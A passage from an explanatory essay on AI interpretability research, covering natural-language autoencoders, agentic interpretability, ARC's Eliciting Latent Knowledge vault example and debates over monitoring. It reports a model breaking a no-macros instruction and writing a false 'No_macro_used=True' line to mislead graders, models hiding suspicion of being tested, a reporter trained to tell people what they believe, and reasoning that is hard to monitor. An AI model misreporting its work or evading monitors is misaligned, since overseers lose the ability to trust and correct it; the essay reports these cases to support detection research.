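The benchmark favoured the autoencoder in some ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the concept behind them, and in a real investigation nobody would know in advance which layer to use. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. They had a reasonable case, since the old rules were written with training data in mind, but the change helps tools that read internals.

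The autoencoder did not help investigators who could search the documents from the first stage of training, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately. Investigators given all the training data did worse, since they tended to look in the later stages, where they expected faults to arise. The autoencoder did help these investigators, but did not help them find significantly more of the habits themselves.

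AI readers can also condense many descriptions into a statistic. Anthropic used them to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. The readers found signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of conversations with real users. Such a count can miss many cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's written reasoning. This was partly because the AI readers saw descriptions of only 50 tokens from each long response, but suspicion was also missing from the descriptions of tokens right next to where the model openly stated it.

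### AI systems as teachers

The commenter who thought science was the wrong comparison argued that if AI systems can read each other, people are very likely better off building AI systems that can explain what they know. One system would interpret the world-model and turn the result into a lesson, so people would not need to read the world-model directly, which is what Ruthenis hopes to do.

Been Kim and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In agentic interpretability, a model helps a person understand it through conversation, adapting its explanations to what it infers the person already knows. Suppose someone wants to learn how a model judges chess positions. The model could have them choose a move, infer from a bad choice that they overvalue material, and pick the next position to correct this. A probe or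 a list of words can't adapt to the reader in this way.

The world champions who studied AlphaZero's solutions had no model that could answer their questions. They might have improved more with one, but nobody has made that comparison.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is difficult, because the person's responses are part of the method and two people may get different lessons. Pupils' own opinions of how much they have learned are a poor measure, because people already overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as zippers, and a fluent teacher could make this worse. It would be better to ask pupils to predict the model's behaviour in new cases after the lesson, and compare their predictions with those of people who had spent the same time reading examples of its behaviour.

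Kim and colleagues also accept that a deceptive model may not cooperate and that the method is less suitable when the stakes are high. Researchers can try to train models to be more open. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes introspection adapters, introduced in April 2026, which train a language model to report behaviour it learned in later training. Researchers can check these reports if they trained the behaviour into the model themselves, but checking is much harder when they have no other source for what the model reports.

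### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which explains why this is so hard. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It controls the vault's machinery and learns to predict what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. To make these predictions, it has to represent what happens in the vault, including things outside the camera's view.

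The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They add a second network, the reporter, which reads the system's internal state and answers questions. People train the reporter by watching thousands of recordings, answering the questions themselves, and rewarding it when its answers match theirs. Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters this training could produce. A direct translator finds what the system represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

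| What happens in the vault | What viewers believe | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief carries it off in view of the camera | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

Suppose people label 1,000 recordings, all like the first two rows. Both reporters score 1,000 out of 1,000, so the owners can't tell from the score which one they have. If three of the recordings contain the trick with the picture and the labellers fall for it, the simulator still scores 1,000 but the translator scores 997, so training favours the simulator, which repeats people's mistakes.

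Real training already shows signs of such an incentive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros, which are a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and put the false line "No_macro_used=True" in its code. An autoencoder's description suggested that the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, though the description could be wrong about the motive.

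#### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the translator, and for each of them they could imagine a case in which it fails:

- Give the labellers AI assistants and more sensors, so that fewer tricks fool them. The simulator could learn to predict what these better-informed people would believe, and a cleverer trick might fool them too.
- Reward reporters for being simple. If the system's concepts are very unlike people's, however, translating them could take more machinery than imitating a person.
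- Reward reporters for answering with little computation, since a translator can reuse what the system has already worked out, while a simulator has to reason its way through the video as a person would. This also fails if translation is complicated enough.
- Check that the answers are consistent with each other. A simulator can pass by consistently describing the world that people believe in.

The objections to simplicity and speed depend on how closely people's concepts match the system's. "Diamond" is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, and if the system represents diamonds much as people do, the translation could be short. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and nobody knows how often the worst case would arise. In early 2022, ARC ran a competition for new ideas, received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in prizes, but the general problem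 remained unsolved.

Others have tried to find out what a model knows without using human answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 100%. If "the diamond is in the vault" gets 90%, "the diamond is not in the vault" should get 10%. Answers read from the directions they found were slightly more accurate than the models' own. But many other properties fit this pattern, including whether a particular person believes the statement. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the questions, and the method tended to detect which word had been added instead of which answer was true.

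The most encouraging experiment is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and colleagues. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then fitted probes on questions without the name, which the models answered truthfully, and used the probes on questions that included it. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the new questions were also harder than those used to fit the probe. So the models usually still represented the right answer while giving a wrong one, and a simple probe could read it. However, people could answer these questions, and a superhuman system would matter most on questions that people can't answer.

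Natural language autoencoders avoid part of the problem because they are trained mainly to recover an activation, not to please a labeller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that they may therefore give honest explanations even of a dishonest model. But the verbaliser is first trained to imitate another model's guesses, and it could keep guessing when nothing penalises wrong guesses.

### Explanations that nobody reads

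ARC responded to this problem by looking for explanations that no person has to understand. The explanation of a network would be a formal object, perhaps as large as the network, and a computer would use it to work out how the network behaves. ARC hopes to find such explanations automatically, alongside ordinary training.

Mathematical proof is one model for this. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved how accurate small transformers are at finding the largest number in a short list. A computer could prove this by testing every possible list, but that soon becomes impractical as lists get longer. Shorter proofs had to use facts about how the network works. But small unexplained errors added up in these proofs, which makes them hard to extend to bigger networks.

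Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu propose a looser standard in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument treats two things as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. It gives a best estimate, which can change when someone points out a connection that was left out.

Suppose a model causes a disaster only if two safeguards fail on the same input, and each fails on one input in 100,000. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail on one input in 10 billion. Suppose someone then examines the weights and finds that both safeguards rely on the same feature, so that when one fails, the other fails half the time. The estimate rises to one in 200,000. Even at this higher rate, testing the model on 10,000 random inputs would miss the problem about 95% of the time, but the explanation reveals it without anyone having to find an input that causes the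 disaster.

ARC also wants to use explanations to detect unusual behaviour. The camera in the vault normally shows a diamond because there is one and light reflects off it into the lens, and the explanation would account for this. If the system later predicts the same picture for a reason the explanation doesn't cover, such as a photograph in front of the lens, an alarm goes off. No reporter has to describe the trick. But a new type of camera might also set off the alarm, and the owners have to be sure that nobody was already using the trick when they collected the normal examples.

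Mallen and colleagues tried a much simpler version, which flagged statistically unusual activations. Given one untruthful answer and one truthful one, it rated the untruthful one as more unusual about 95% of the time. This suggests that alarms can work without a formal explanation, at least when the misbehaviour is as distinctive as the mistakes about Bob.

ARC's programme is still at an early stage. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers produce very unlikely words. Methods that extrapolated from the models' activations did better than random testing, but searching for inputs that produce such words did better still. In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random testing can with the same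 computing power.

In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each, as a challenge to other researchers. Some of the networks find the second-largest number in a list. ARC had a good account of such networks with 10 and 32 weights but only a partial account of one with 432, far fewer than the billions of weights in the models that people want to check.

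### The dispute over what to aim for

Nanda and colleagues' shift away from complete reverse-engineering can be seen as a change in how they judge interpretability methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging methods by whether they help with a specific safety problem, using tasks that give a clear result on today's models. By this standard, understanding a model is valuable if it helps with that problem.

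Their main example is a method that Lindsey's team at Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested, so researchers want to reduce that suspicion. Typically, they record activations for a prompt stating that the model is being tested and for a similar prompt that doesn't, and take the difference. They then weaken this pattern during the real test, without needing to know what it consists of. Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that such simple steering proved more effective than complicated methods.

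Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on networks with few connections, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He argues that understanding a mechanism can help people tell which explanation is right when a model's behaviour fits several, as it would if the model were only pretending to share its developers' goals. He also expects future systems to be very different from today's, and thinks people are more likely to know whether a safety method will keep working if they know why it works now. He cites sparse circuits as evidence of progress in the field.

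The vault example supports Gao's first reason, because the two reporters give the same answers in every training case and differ only in their internal workings. But his team has worked out only simple circuits in small networks, and the pragmatic researchers have to deal with large models that companies are already using.

Cammarata is more optimistic about large models than most. He counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimates, from preliminary tests on Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of these have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. This contradicts the common view that most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. In his account, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", so its responses look unrelated unless one knows its history. He thinks AI agents could now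 run the experiments needed to study such neurons on a large scale.

Others doubt that this makes much difference. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton, of ARC, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate measures something different from Cammarata's figures, which are mostly about naming what neurons respond to. Someone could name every neuron in a network and still not know how billions of weights combine them into an answer.

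Anthropic's priorities have moved towards Nanda's side. In December 2026, Lindsey said his team's main applications were catching bad behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. He noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A method that may take ten years does little to help with these models. His team still does basic research on how models think and how training generalises, which is closer to what Gao wants.

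### Which uses need a person who understands

Monitoring mostly needs a reliable check. A company with millions of AI conversations a day can't have people read them all, and it would gain little if they understood each one. It needs a detector that catches most bad cases without too many false alarms, and it can measure the detector's accuracy by planting test cases. Predictions that people can test directly also mostly need a reliable check. A biologist can use a predicted protein structure after confirming it in the laboratory, even if nobody knows how the model arrived at it.

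People who want to learn new science from a model need to understand it themselves, because understanding is their goal. If an AI system interprets the model's concepts but doesn't explain them to biologists, the biologists have no new idea about proteins to work with.

Investigations need both kinds of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. An automatic check can flag the mismatch, but someone still has to decide whether the model was being deceptive. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, which the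 researchers took as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method for tracing the calculation confirmed that the model's own result influenced its answer more than the tool's did.

Lindsey lists clear public communication among the reasons for such investigations. A court or regulator deciding who is responsible for an AI system's actions will want an explanation it can follow and question. It would have good reason to reject another AI system's unexplained statement that the first system meant no harm.

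Even when a check runs without people, someone has to understand what it tests. This was true of the formal proof about Yang-Mills theory, and it would be true of the vault, whose owners could easily mistake a guarantee that the camera will always show a diamond for a guarantee that the diamond is safe.
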